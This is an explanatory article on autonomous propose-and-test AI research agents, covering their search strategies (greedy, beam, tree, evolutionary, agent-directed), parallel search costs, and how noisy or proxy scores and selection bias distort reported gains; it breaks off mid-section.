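# Autonomous AI research agents that propose and test candidates: how they search and how their search is evaluated

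## What a propose-and-test research agent is

A propose-and-test research agent is software that searches for better solutions to a technical problem by trial and error. A language model writes a complete proposal, a separate program or laboratory test scores it, and the model uses the score to write its next proposal. The proposals, or *candidates*, may be computer programs, recipes for training a neural network, or molecules. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times without human involvement.

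The language model, or the agent built on it, is the *proposer*. Whatever produces the score is the *evaluator*. A record holds the past candidates with their scores, and a *search strategy* decides which of them the next candidate builds on. The *evaluation budget* caps what a run may spend, whether in evaluations, hours, money or tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). A stopping rule ends the run when the budget is gone, or sooner if, say, the scores have stopped improving. Engineers use the word *scaffold* for the software around the model: its prompts, tools and memory, and the search strategy. Put together, the parts make a short program:

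```
history = [(baseline, evaluate(baseline))]
while spent(history) < budget and not stop(history):
    parents   = select(history)              # search strategy
    candidate = propose(parents, history)    # proposer
    score     = evaluate(candidate)          # evaluator
    history.append((candidate, score))       # record, failures included
return best(history)
```

The baseline is usually a working solution that a person supplies. The last line returns the *incumbent*, the best-scoring candidate found so far. Systems differ mostly in `select`, which may build only on the incumbent or go back to older candidates, and in `propose`, which may show the model the whole record or only the parents. In the usual design the language model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn during a run only through the record.

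Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, divides such systems more finely, into eight components, and counts the evaluator as one of them instead of treating it as outside infrastructure. This is because the evaluator computes a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the quality the researcher wants, and a reported gain is meaningful only to the extent that the two match. Akhbari also argues that saying one "autoresearcher" beats another is ambiguous unless we know which component changed, since a stronger model, a better starting point or a less strict evaluator can each raise the final score.

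### Karpathy's autoresearch

A very small example of the loop is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. The agent's task is to improve the training of a small language model. There are three main files (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and contains the evaluator, and the agent may not change it. The second defines the model, the optimiser that adjusts its weights and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which the human user edits. Any coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, can act as the proposer.

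Each candidate trains for exactly five minutes on a single GPU, not counting start-up time. That allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The fixed time also makes very different candidates comparable. A larger model, for example, may learn more from each training step but complete fewer steps, and its score reflects both effects. However, Karpathy acknowledges that results from different hardware are not comparable.

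The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb, which the evaluator computes on text outside the training data. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the model pays a cost of −log₂ p bits: 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 4 bits for 1/16. Bits per byte is the sum of these costs divided by the length of the text in bytes:

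bpb = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token and B is the number of bytes. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. Lower scores are better. A model that scores 1.0 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size, since a byte is normally stored in eight bits.

Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose one model treats the eight-letter word "research" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/256, for a loss of 8 bits per token. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits per token. Both models have a total loss of 8 bits on the word, or 1 bit per byte.

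If val_bpb falls, the agent keeps its edit and works from the new version of the file. If not, it restores the old one. In his launch post, which Garry's List quotes, Karpathy describes the agent as working on a branch in git, a version-control system, and adding to it as it finds better settings. In the pseudocode above, `select` would always return the incumbent, a rule called greedy hill-climbing. Karpathy's default file limits only the length of each experiment and tells the agent to continue until a person interrupts it, although *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) relays an analyst's description in which the instructions include a stopping criterion.

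VentureBeat reported that one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a set of course notes, gives the same result and lists another session, in which 89 experiments lowered it from 0.9979 to 0.9773. The 126-experiment run had an advantage because the agent began by applying changes that had worked in an earlier session, including halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights) and adding a ninth layer to the network.

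It is hard to tell from the number alone whether a drop of 2.8 per cent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697, is a lot. When a user asked, Karpathy replied that the agent was optimising performance for a given amount of computing and that the gains were real and substantial.

In a longer run, Karpathy left an agent for about two days to tune a 12-layer model in nanochat, his compact codebase for training a small chatbot from scratch. VentureBeat and Kahn both report, from his posts, that the agent tried about 700 changes and that about 20 of them helped, or one in 35. He then applied the 20 to a larger model and measured its "time to GPT-2". Karpathy (2025) defines this in *nanochat* as the time that a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a combined measure named CORE. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent.

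Karpathy confirms the two times in the project's *Leaderboard* file, but does not give the counts of 700 and 20 there. In the entry for 9 March 2026, he credits every improvement in the new version to "a private version of autoresearch", so the set-up may have differed from the public one. He trained the final model five times, and its average CORE score was 0.2690, above GPT-2's 0.2565. He made one step in the speed-up himself. The better recipe gave higher quality than he needed, so he shortened the training run, lowering the ratio of training tokens to model parameters from 9.5 to 8.7 and stopping when the validation loss was only just better than the previous record's.

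This is stronger evidence than an overnight drop in val_bpb because the changes were found on a 12-layer model and still helped a 24-layer one. CORE, which draws on 22 tests, is also not the score that the public version of autoresearch optimises.

For comparison, the previous leaderboard entry, from a few days earlier, had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27 per cent, just by switching to a training dataset that a human contributor had found. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made that switch, because the choice of data is in the file it may not edit. Restricting what an agent can edit therefore also limits which improvements it can discover.

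### Ancestors and neighbours

The loop is older than language models. In genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza set out in a 1992 book of that name, the evaluator scores a population of programs, and the proposer makes random changes to a program or swaps pieces between two good ones. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), replaced the random changes with a language model that read high-scoring programs and wrote a new one. It found a larger cap set in eight dimensions (a set of points in a particular grid, no three of them in a line) than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at the same company introduced in 2025, could edit whole files, while FunSearch evolved one function at a time. It built on programs from a database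 of earlier attempts, and found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. In both systems an ordinary program ran the loop and called the model for a single step. A coding agent can run the loop itself. It reads the log, edits the file, launches the test and acts on the result, following a few sentences of instructions that replace much of the search strategy. Autoresearch works this way, and so do the entries in a contest run by Prime Intellect, where agents such as Codex and Claude Code try to reduce the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a set validation loss.

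A propose-and-test agent starts from a question that someone else has already turned into a numerical score. This distinguishes it from systems that write whole research papers, though the press often groups the two together. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents one such system, The AI Scientist, which comes up with research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, plots the data, writes the manuscript and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a major machine-learning conference's workshop, which had an acceptance rate of 70 per cent. Other people must judge the arguments in its papers, since no program can determine in five minutes whether a paper is good.

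The two kinds can overlap, since one mode of The AI Scientist searches over experiments. But the distinction matters for claims about capability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists "open-ended optimization of defined metrics", with autoresearch as its example, among the things existing evidence shows AI can do, and treats end-to-end research projects as a separate, unsettled question.

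### Exploration, exploitation and two yardsticks

Any agent with a limited budget has to divide it between *exploitation*, refining candidates already known to score well, and *exploration*, testing unfamiliar ones to learn about untested regions. Suppose that small adjustments to the current best candidate gain 0.001 bits per byte each. An untried architecture has a one-in-ten chance of raising the gain to 0.003 per run, but testing it takes one run that gains nothing itself. With ten runs left, ten small adjustments gain 0.010. Trying the architecture first leaves nine runs, which gain 0.027 if it works and 0.009 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.0108, slightly more than the adjustments alone. With three runs left, adjustments are better, gaining 0.003 against an average of 0.0024. The two options break even at six runs. An agent that explores early and refines late may therefore be behaving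 sensibly.

Greedy hill-climbing makes exploration harder than you would expect from this sum. A new architecture often needs its own learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) before it performs well, so its first trial may score slightly worse than the incumbent, in which case the agent reverts it. A proposer that reads the record might later retry the architecture with a better learning rate, but the keep-or-revert rule doesn't require this, so how much an agent explores depends on the model's tendencies as well as the search strategy.

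Machine-learning researchers automated this kind of search, under the name AutoML, long before language models could do it. Kahn reports that some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML. Karpathy answered that the older architecture-search methods were far weaker, because his agent is a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". Settling the disagreement requires giving the agent and an older method the same budget and comparing their results. Two older methods are the usual baselines.

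Random search draws each candidate independently from a space of settings that a person has specified, without using earlier scores, and returns the best one. The chance that at least one of n draws lands in the best 5 per cent of the space is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 95 per cent at 59 draws, however many settings there are. Autoresearch can test about a hundred candidates in a night. If an agent cannot beat random search over the same space with the same budget, there is no evidence that its reasoning about earlier results has helped.

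*Bayesian optimisation* uses the earlier results to choose the next test. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts a score for each untested setting with an estimate of the uncertainty, and combines the two in a formula. Suppose the model predicts 0.975 bits per byte for setting A, give or take 0.001, and 0.978 for setting B, give or take 0.010. One common formula subtracts twice the uncertainty from the prediction and picks the lowest result. This gives 0.973 for A and 0.958 for B, so the method tests B, whose predicted score is worse but more uncertain. The formula makes the balance between exploration and exploitation explicit, so anyone can inspect or change it, whereas a language model also strikes a balance but has no such formula to inspect.

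Both baselines search only the settings and ranges that a person lists in advance, while a language model can write code that no such list contains. This complicates any comparison between the baselines and a language model, including those that researchers have since run on autoresearch itself, because a person who writes a good list has already done part of the search.

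## How the agent chooses which candidate to build on

To produce a new candidate, a research agent's search strategy first picks one or more earlier candidates as *parents*, and its language model then modifies them. In most systems, the model's prompt includes only candidates that the strategy selects, so a poor choice of parent can lead even a good model to produce weak candidates.

### Greedy hill climbing and beam search

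Greedy hill climbing, the keep-or-revert rule of Karpathy's autoresearch, needs to store only the best candidate so far. The model works from that candidate's code and any log of past attempts the scaffold provides. Using the whole budget to improve one candidate is efficient as long as single edits still produce gains. Eventually the search tends to reach a *local optimum*, a candidate that no single edit improves even though a quite different one would score higher. *RankEvolve* (2026), which used a language model to evolve ranking algorithms for search engines, rejected the greedy rule for this reason.

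Beam search keeps k candidates instead of one. In each round, the model writes several variants of each parent, the evaluator scores them all, and the k best become the next parents. The model typically sees one parent at a time. With three parents and four variants of each, a round takes 12 evaluations, so a night of 100 tests allows eight rounds. Greedy search could make up to 100 successive changes in the same night. Beam search makes fewer successive changes, but it also explores variants of the second- and third-best candidates.

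*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) offers some evidence that lower-scoring candidates are worth building on. Its agents developed variants of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models, and built on three parents per round. In 11 of 21 comparable rounds, the best descendant came from a parent other than the top-scoring one. In one round, the parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The weakest parent's line eventually reached 52.5, the best of the three, while the strongest parent's line peaked at 48.4. A greedy search, which builds only on the top scorer, would have dropped the weakest parent. The top-scoring parent did lead to the best descendant in the other 10 rounds, compared with about seven expected by chance, but with only 21 rounds that difference could be luck.

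A beam can also lose its diversity. If one good change produces four similar variants that all outscore everything else, the next three parents are near-copies of each other, and the search is greedy again but uses three times the compute.

### Tree search

Tree search discards nothing. It stores every candidate as a node linked to its parent, and for each node it records how often the search has tried that node or its descendants, and the mean score of those tries. To choose a parent, the program starts at the root, which is the original solution, and at each branching moves to the child with the highest value of

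mean score + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to the node above it, and c is a constant set by the designer. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely visited. When the program reaches a node with room for another child, it gives the model that node's code, often with the code of its ancestors, and the model writes a new candidate. The program then updates the counts and means back to the root. Kocsis and Szepesvári published this rule in 2006 as UCT, for "upper confidence bound for trees". *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites MCTS-AHD as a system that applies UCT to programs written by a language model.

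Suppose that a node has had 20 visits, that it has three branches, and that c is 0.3:

| Branch | Visits | Mean score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.950 |
| B | 6 | 0.740 | 0.212 | 0.952 |
| C | 2 | 0.650 | 0.367 | 1.017 |

The search chooses C, which has the lowest mean but only two visits. If the new candidate built from C scores 0.60, C's mean falls to 0.633 and its bonus to 0.302, for a total of 0.936. The search then chooses B, whose total is now 0.954, just ahead of A's 0.951. With c set to 0.1, the search would have chosen A first.

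The exploration constant c has to suit the scale of the scores. In autoresearch, where a gain of 0.001 bits per byte matters, a c of 0.3 would outweigh the differences in score, and the search would visit every branch about equally often. A branch's mean score can also mislead, because a researcher wants one excellent candidate, and a branch with one record score and nine crashes has a very poor mean. Designers can use each branch's best score instead, at the risk of favoring a branch because of one lucky measurement.

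### Evolutionary search with islands and archives

AlphaEvolve keeps its candidates in a database. To create a new one, the system samples a parent and a few other programs, called inspirations, and puts them all in the prompt with their scores. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) illustrates this with an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with an average score of 0.513, the current program with 0.624, and a request for a new idea. The language model replies with blocks of code to find and replace, which add layers to the network and change its optimiser. The software applies these edits to the parent, and the evaluator scores the resulting child, which is then added to the database. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

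The sampling rule matters most here, but Novikov and colleagues say little about it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that they name MAP-Elites and island models as inspirations for the database but give no further details. The details come from open systems that follow the same design.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, sorts candidates into a grid by features other than their score and keeps only the best in each cell. *RankEvolve* uses two features: the length of the code, and how many edits separate it from the other programs in the population. Suppose a cell holds a long program that scores 0.90. A similar long program that scores 0.85 falls in the same cell, so MAP-Elites rejects it. If a short program that scores 0.60 falls in an empty cell, MAP-Elites keeps it despite its lower score, because it might lead to new kinds of programs.

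*GAE* (2026) measures such an archive by summing the scores in all its filled cells. As long as no score is negative, the replacement rule guarantees that this sum never falls. But the sum rewards variety only in the features chosen for the grid. If one feature is program length, for example, two programs with the same algorithm can fill separate cells because their lengths differ, while two quite different algorithms of similar length can compete for one cell.

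Islands also protect variety by dividing the population into groups that evolve separately. A child stays on its parent's island, but copies of the best programs occasionally migrate to neighbouring islands. The system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands by default, with migration every 25 iterations. Every island soon holds descendants of the same program if migration is too frequent, but if it is too rare, the search wastes effort repeating discoveries already made on neighbouring islands.

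OpenEvolve combines both ideas by giving each island its own grid, and a separate archive holds the top performers across all islands (*ThetaEvolve*). *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) lists further parts, including epsilon-greedy exploration, which usually picks a strong parent but picks one at random with a small fixed probability. ShinkaEvolve adds a novelty filter and a rule for choosing among several language models. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe this rule as bandit-based, meaning that it favours models that have worked well so far while still trying the others.

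When *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) is exploiting, it picks a parent with probability proportional to 1 divided by the program's rank. Among five programs, the best has a 44 per cent chance and the worst 9 per cent. Because the formula uses ranks, it works the same way whether scores differ by 0.001 or by 1,000, which avoids the scaling problem in UCT. The model receives the parent, some of its ancestors and a few other programs as inspiration. When CodeEvolve is exploring, it picks the parent uniformly at random, has a second model rewrite the instructions, and leaves out the ancestors so that they don't influence the new candidate. A scheduler makes exploration more likely when the best program stops improving.

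Assumpção and colleagues compared CodeEvolve with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on nine problems, using models from 2025 and equal budgets, and found that CodeEvolve produced the best solution on six. They attribute this to the way its parts interact, since no single part was enough in their tests. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, compared 30 fixed search strategies at equal budgets. Across different models and problems, no strategy consistently beat a simple baseline, and OpenEvolve's complete design finished last. A strategy that wins on one set of problems may therefore have little advantage on the next.

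Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a service. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the system normally chooses parents by score, but when there are several objectives, users can set a probability of drawing parents from the Pareto front. The reference calls the system "a monotonic hill-climbing algorithm", which is a loose description because it also has settings for islands. The default model has changed three times since June 2026, most recently to Gemini 4 Argon on 26 October, so a result from the 2025 system may understate what the same search strategy can do today.

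### When the agent decides what to revisit

All of these strategies follow a rule that a person wrote before the run. This can be true even when the proposer is a coding agent. In Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), the software samples the parent and gives the agent a copy to edit, although the agent can consult the database while it works.

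AgentDiscover (October 2026) also lets the agent choose which candidate to build on. It stores every candidate in a graph database, along with the candidate's parents and the ideas it uses. A coding agent such as Claude Code starts with a description of the task and a summary of the database. It writes its own queries to look up past attempts, runs experiments, and submits a candidate to a separate server, which returns the score and the number of candidates the agent can still submit. When the agent finds that it has stalled, or when its context has become expensive to reread, it records a lesson and ends the session. A fresh agent then continues with the same database.

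Many of the older rules can be written as single queries. Asking for the best candidate for each idea is MAP-Elites with ideas as the cells. Asking for the number of tries and the best score for each idea gives the agent roughly the information that UCT uses, but the agent decides how to weigh the two. Farahbakhsh and colleagues collected more than 2,500 queries that agents wrote. On one task, every top candidate used the same family of tree algorithms, so the agent looked up the best score outside that family. On another, every candidate above 0.99 had the same parent, so the agent went back to that parent instead of editing the current best candidate. A third query searched the lessons of past sessions for algorithms that several of them had recommended but no candidate had tried, which a rule that uses only scores could not find.

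In one test, a public task from Anthropic, the agent speeds up a program on a simulated processor and is scored on the number of clock cycles the program takes. With Claude Opus 5 and $118 per run, AgentDiscover reached 960 cycles. The other systems reached 1,098 (EvoX), 1,148 (CORAL), 1,156 (ShinkaEvolve) and 1,174 (OpenEvolve). AgentDiscover also had the lowest count in a second run, with 1,010 cycles against 1,139 for EvoX.

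This is good evidence for AgentDiscover as a whole, but weaker evidence that agents choose parent candidates better than fixed rules do. CORAL also lets its agents direct the search, and it finished behind EvoX, which uses a more conventional evolutionary loop and revises its selection rule when progress stalls. AgentDiscover's agent can also run experiments before submitting anything, and it starts fresh sessions. Either feature might explain much of the gain.

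In AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary algorithm runs the search and a better language model can improve only the mutations, whereas in AgentDiscover a better model can also improve the choice of what to mutate. Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect this to be an advantage as models improve, and they appeal to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. But the design also makes scores harder to interpret. With a fixed search strategy, a researcher can swap the model, hold everything else constant, and learn which model writes better candidates. If one model beats another in AgentDiscover, it may have written better candidates or picked better parents, and someone has to read the query log to find out which.

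### How accumulated context narrows the search

An agent that directs its own search can also stop it. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a CORAL run with a budget of a billion tokens in which the last improvement came at 231 million. After that, the agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal. In 98 per cent of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools, despite prompts to continue. CORAL restarts each agent in its old conversation, so every restarted agent could read its own earlier decision to stop.

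Less extreme versions of this problem appear in systems with fixed strategies. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200 experiments and identifies three failure modes. In *context pollution*, the record fills up with failures because most attempts fail, and the model keeps proposing variations on the ideas it reads there. In *mode collapse*, the model refines what it already has and stops trying anything different. In *weak collaboration*, parallel islands exchange programs on a fixed timetable, whether or not any island needs them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to recover the equation of an oscillator from synthetic data, runs that did not find a good equation early were unlikely to find one later.

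PACEvolve addresses each of these problems. To limit context pollution, it keeps a list of ideas separate from the tests of each idea and caps the length of both. When a list is full, the model summarises the tests or drops the least promising ideas. A permanent record of failures stops the model from trying them again.

Against mode collapse, the software measures how much of the remaining gap to a target score r each step closes. If the best error so far falls from s₁ to s₂, the progress is

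R = (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ − r)

If the target is zero, a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 gives a progress score R of 0.2, and so does a fall from 0.010 to 0.008. A step without improvement gives an R of zero. The software keeps a running average, m = β × (previous m) + (1 − β) × R, in which β sets how slowly old progress fades. If β is 0.9, seven steps without improvement cut the average by about half. When the average drops below a threshold, the software returns to an earlier state, usually one from early in the run, and deletes everything after that state from the model's context.

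The third remedy uses the same trigger. A stalled island can either backtrack in this way or borrow from another island, and it is more likely to borrow if the other island has closed more of its gap.

Yan and colleagues added these parts one at a time and ran each version ten times for 1,000 iterations. Managing the context improved the average and best runs, but the worst runs stayed poor. Pruning removes weak ideas, so it never removes the leading idea, even when the search is stuck on it. Backtracking eliminated the very poor runs but made the best ones slightly worse, because it took budget away from refinement. The full system's error averaged −6.11 on a log10 scale, where lower is better, compared with −5.40 for OpenEvolve and −5.35 for ShinkaEvolve. Its own runs ranged from −4.73 to −8.24, so the result of a single run depended more on luck than on the choice of system.

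Zhang and colleagues go further and give every call to the model a fresh context. The software stores the candidates and results. An agent called the Advisor reads a summary of them and assigns an experiment to each of several Workers. A Worker sees the task, its assignment, its own current candidate and the result of its last trial. It can keep working on a candidate that scores below the best one so far, which gives a new approach time to improve.

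With GPT-5.5 and a billion tokens per run, this system averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs on Anthropic's processor task (lower is better), compared with 1,276 for SwarmResearch, 1,343 for EvoX and 1,350 for CORAL. Its worst run beat the best of the other systems' nine runs. On four large software-engineering tasks, with one run each, it trailed the strongest competitor after a quarter of the budget but led at the end, so a test stopped at that point would have ranked the systems differently.

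In one further run, the Workers could read the full history and each other's candidates. That run ended at 1,336 cycles, 224 worse than the average with restricted contexts. This was only one run, but restricted contexts also did better in shorter tests from shared starting points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these tests varied what each agent could see, but not whether it kept its conversation. For that comparison, they cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that coding agents at first improved faster than repeated independent sampling but fell behind it as their sessions grew. Several shorter sessions could therefore beat one long session with the same total budget.

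### Fork-and-flush

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, tested the effect of a fresh context more directly. They first ran the same agent eight times, independently, on one programming problem. The runs levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and more computing did not close the gaps. The researchers then had a language model judge which submissions took similar approaches, and used its answers to map the submissions. Each run stayed mostly in one region of the map, which they call an *idea basin*.

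Their October 2026 method tries to get agents out of these basins:

1. Start four agents from nothing, give each about 6 per cent of the budget, and keep the one with the best score.
2. Let that agent continue alone until the run has spent 33 per cent of the budget.
3. Make four copies of its files (the fork) and give each copy to an agent with an empty conversation (the flush). After another 6 per cent each, keep the best.
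4. Let the winner continue alone, and repeat the fork and flush at 66 per cent.

On these figures, the nine losing branches use about 54 per cent of the budget. The researchers compared the method with a single long run and with best-of-4, which splits the budget between four independent runs and keeps only the best result, discarding 75 per cent of the work. All three methods had the same total budget, between about $60 and $1,000 per run depending on the task. The agents used GPT-5.6 Terra on 11 tasks and GPT-5.5 on the other two.

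| Method | Average normalised score, 13 tasks |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.47 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking task, in which a single run solved an average of 155 of 200 instances and fork-and-flush solved 145. Cai and colleagues report improvements of 66 and 44 per cent in normalised scores, which rescale each task's results to run from 0 to 1. The raw gains vary widely, with the average rising from 23.7 to 57.5 on one task and from 72.6 to 72.8 on another.

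On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tried each half of the method alone. A single run scored 0.45, flushing the context without forking scored 0.55, forking without flushing scored 0.57, and doing both scored 0.71. A fresh context helps even when the agent inherits the same files, which supports the view that the old conversation was part of the problem. It does not help reliably, so forking gives the search more chances to benefit. In one fork on a shape-packing task, three of the four fresh agents stayed close to where they had started, while the fourth jumped to a new basin and scored best.

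Instructing the agent to choose a fundamentally different approach had no measurable effect on which branch won. Two of the four branches in each later round received this instruction, and they won 81 of 178 rounds (46 per cent), compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Cai and colleagues fork on a fixed timetable because an automatic trigger worked badly. They first tried forking whenever progress stalled, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before the trigger fired, partly because even tiny improvements counted as progress and reset it. PACEvolve's running average should be less affected by tiny improvements, which barely raise it. But calculating that average requires a target score to measure the remaining gap, and many open-ended tasks don't have an obvious one.

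### The cost of searching in parallel

Forks, islands and teams of Workers all allow several tests to run at once, and sometimes the hardware requires it. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaEvolve on 100 chips. But a parallel test starts before the others finish, so the incumbent it builds on may be out of date by the time the test ends.

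Suppose the incumbent in autoresearch scores 0.980 bits per byte and two agents edit it at the same time. The first finishes with 0.976, and its version becomes the incumbent. The second finishes with 0.977, which is better than the version it started from but worse than the new incumbent. Accepting the second edit would undo the first agent's gain, but rejecting it may waste a useful idea. The system could combine the two edits, but it would need another test to find out whether the combination is better. If their effects add up, the score will be 0.973, but if both edits fixed the same problem, the combination may be no better than the first edit alone.

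This affects archives and islands less, because they can store the second candidate as a possible parent without comparing it to the incumbent. Testing in batches still limits how many changes can build on one another. A hundred tests allow up to a hundred successive changes when run one at a time, but only ten when run in batches of ten.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of Workers on Anthropic's processor task, where fewer cycles are better, while holding the budget at a billion tokens. A quarter of the way through the budget, one Worker had reached 1,151 cycles and 15 Workers only 1,325. By the end, one Worker had reached 1,109 cycles in 98 hours, and 15 Workers had reached 1,107 in 15 hours. Farahbakhsh and colleagues similarly found, with Claude Haiku 4.5, that four agents reached good solutions sooner than one but showed no clear advantage for the same money. Parallel search seems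 to save time, but it may produce worse results if the budget is small.

In *ALPS*, the language model only proposes edits, and a separate scheduler decides which version each edit should start from, which kinds of edit to favour, and how many tests to run at once. When the current best version changes, the scheduler can move a promising edit onto the new version and test it again. It promotes a candidate only if the gain is large enough to stand out from measurement noise. *ALPS* compares this method with serial search and simple parallel search, run for equal lengths of time, on an autoresearch benchmark and on choosing a data mixture for fine-tuning a Qwen3 model. Preliminary results suggest that the scheduler can make gains accumulate, as they do in serial search, while keeping most of the speed of parallel testing.

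## How candidates are scored, and what noise and proxy scores do to the search

Search strategies compare scores to decide which candidates to build on, so an error in one score can misdirect the rest of the search. A score's reliability depends on how the evaluator produces it.

### Exact checks, noisy measurements and proxy scores

Circle packing, a common test problem for these agents, has an exact evaluator. The agent writes a program that places 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, aiming to make the sum of the radii as large as possible. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, then adds up the radii. It always gives the same packing the same score. If the check is correct, a packing that scores above the previous record is a real improvement, however many others the agent tried first.

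A training run usually starts from random weights and reads its data in a random order, so the same recipe scores slightly differently each time. A laboratory assay, which measures something like how strongly a protein binds to its target, also varies between repeats. Each reading is the candidate's true value plus a random error. If the errors have standard deviation s, the average of r independent readings has a standard error of s/√r, so halving the error of a single reading takes four readings.

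Scoring a candidate repeatedly doesn't help when the proxy score measures the wrong thing. A program that predicts from a molecule's structure whether the molecule will kill bacteria may return the same prediction every time, but the molecule might be toxic or impossible to make. Akhbari calls the difference between the evaluator's score and true quality the *proxy-quality gap*, and notes that nobody can compute true quality in practice. He also uses the distinction between score and quality to clarify the complaint that research agents lack taste. An agent may propose unoriginal candidates, or its evaluator may fail to score good ones highly, and the two problems need different fixes.

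A score can be both noisy and a proxy. In autoresearch, val_bpb can vary between runs of the same recipe, and the recipe that does best after five minutes of training might not do best after five days.

### Why the best reading is usually too high

Suppose an agent tests n equally good candidates once each, and the scoring errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The agent picks the candidate with the highest score. Because the candidates are equally good, that score exceeds the candidate's true value by the largest of the n errors.

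Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single error is below x standard deviations. The largest error is below x standard deviations only if all n errors are, and the errors are independent, so

P(largest error < x × s) = Φ(x)ⁿ

The median of the largest error is the x at which this probability is one half, so Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/n). For n = 10, the right-hand side is 0.933, and a table of the normal distribution gives x = 1.50. For n = 100, it is 0.9931, which gives x = 2.46. The mean largest errors are slightly higher, at 1.54 and 2.51. The best of ten readings is therefore too high by about 1.5s, and the best of a hundred by about 2.5s, although no individual reading is biased.

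This *selection bias* grows slowly with the number of candidates (it is 3.2s for a thousand) but in direct proportion to the noise. An agent with 100 evaluations could test 25 candidates four times each instead of 100 candidates once. The noise in each average would be s/2, and the best average would be too high by only about 1.0s, but the agent would try a quarter as many ideas. The same bias affects researchers who pick the best of several agent scaffolds after a few noisy runs of each.

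Assuming higher scores are better, the keep-if-better rule in autoresearch accepts a candidate if its reading exceeds the incumbent's stored reading. If no edit makes any real difference, the first edit has a 1/2 chance of beating the baseline. The second is accepted only if it has the highest of three readings, which has a probability of 1/3, and the k-th is accepted with probability 1/(k + 1). Over 100 useless edits, the expected number accepted is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2. The best-so-far curve then looks like progress, rising by about 2.5s in total over four or so steps.

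The rule also makes real progress harder. Suppose the incumbent's stored reading is 2.5s too high. A new candidate that is truly better by 1s will beat it only if the candidate's reading is more than 1.5s too high, which happens about 7 per cent of the time. If the agent measured the incumbent again for each comparison, the better candidate would win 76 per cent of the time. But an edit with no benefit would win half the time, and each comparison would take two evaluations.

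These figures allow a rough check of the overnight autoresearch run that lowered val_bpb by 0.028 in 126 experiments. Luck alone could produce that drop if repeat runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of about 0.011, more than 1 per cent of the score. That would be a very noisy training test, so most of the drop is probably real. Chance could much more easily explain a single accepted step of 0.001.

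A *held-out test* removes selection bias by scoring the winner on a measurement that played no part in choosing it. The new error is as likely to be negative as positive, so on average the winner's held-out score equals its true value. Programming contests do this when they show entrants a public score but rank them by a private one. If the agent sees the held-out score and adjusts its work, or a researcher tests ten finalists and reports the best, the test becomes part of the selection and the bias returns. A held-out test that uses the same metric also doesn't close the gap between the proxy and quality. Testing on fresh text can confirm that val_bpb really fell, but not that users will find the model more helpful.

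### How often accepted improvements are false

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often keep-if-better rules go wrong. Their agent, based on the small 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved a program that classifies forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, it proposed up to eight changes, and the software scored them on the same 2,000 examples every time. The researchers then scored each accepted change on 50,000 examples that the search never used.

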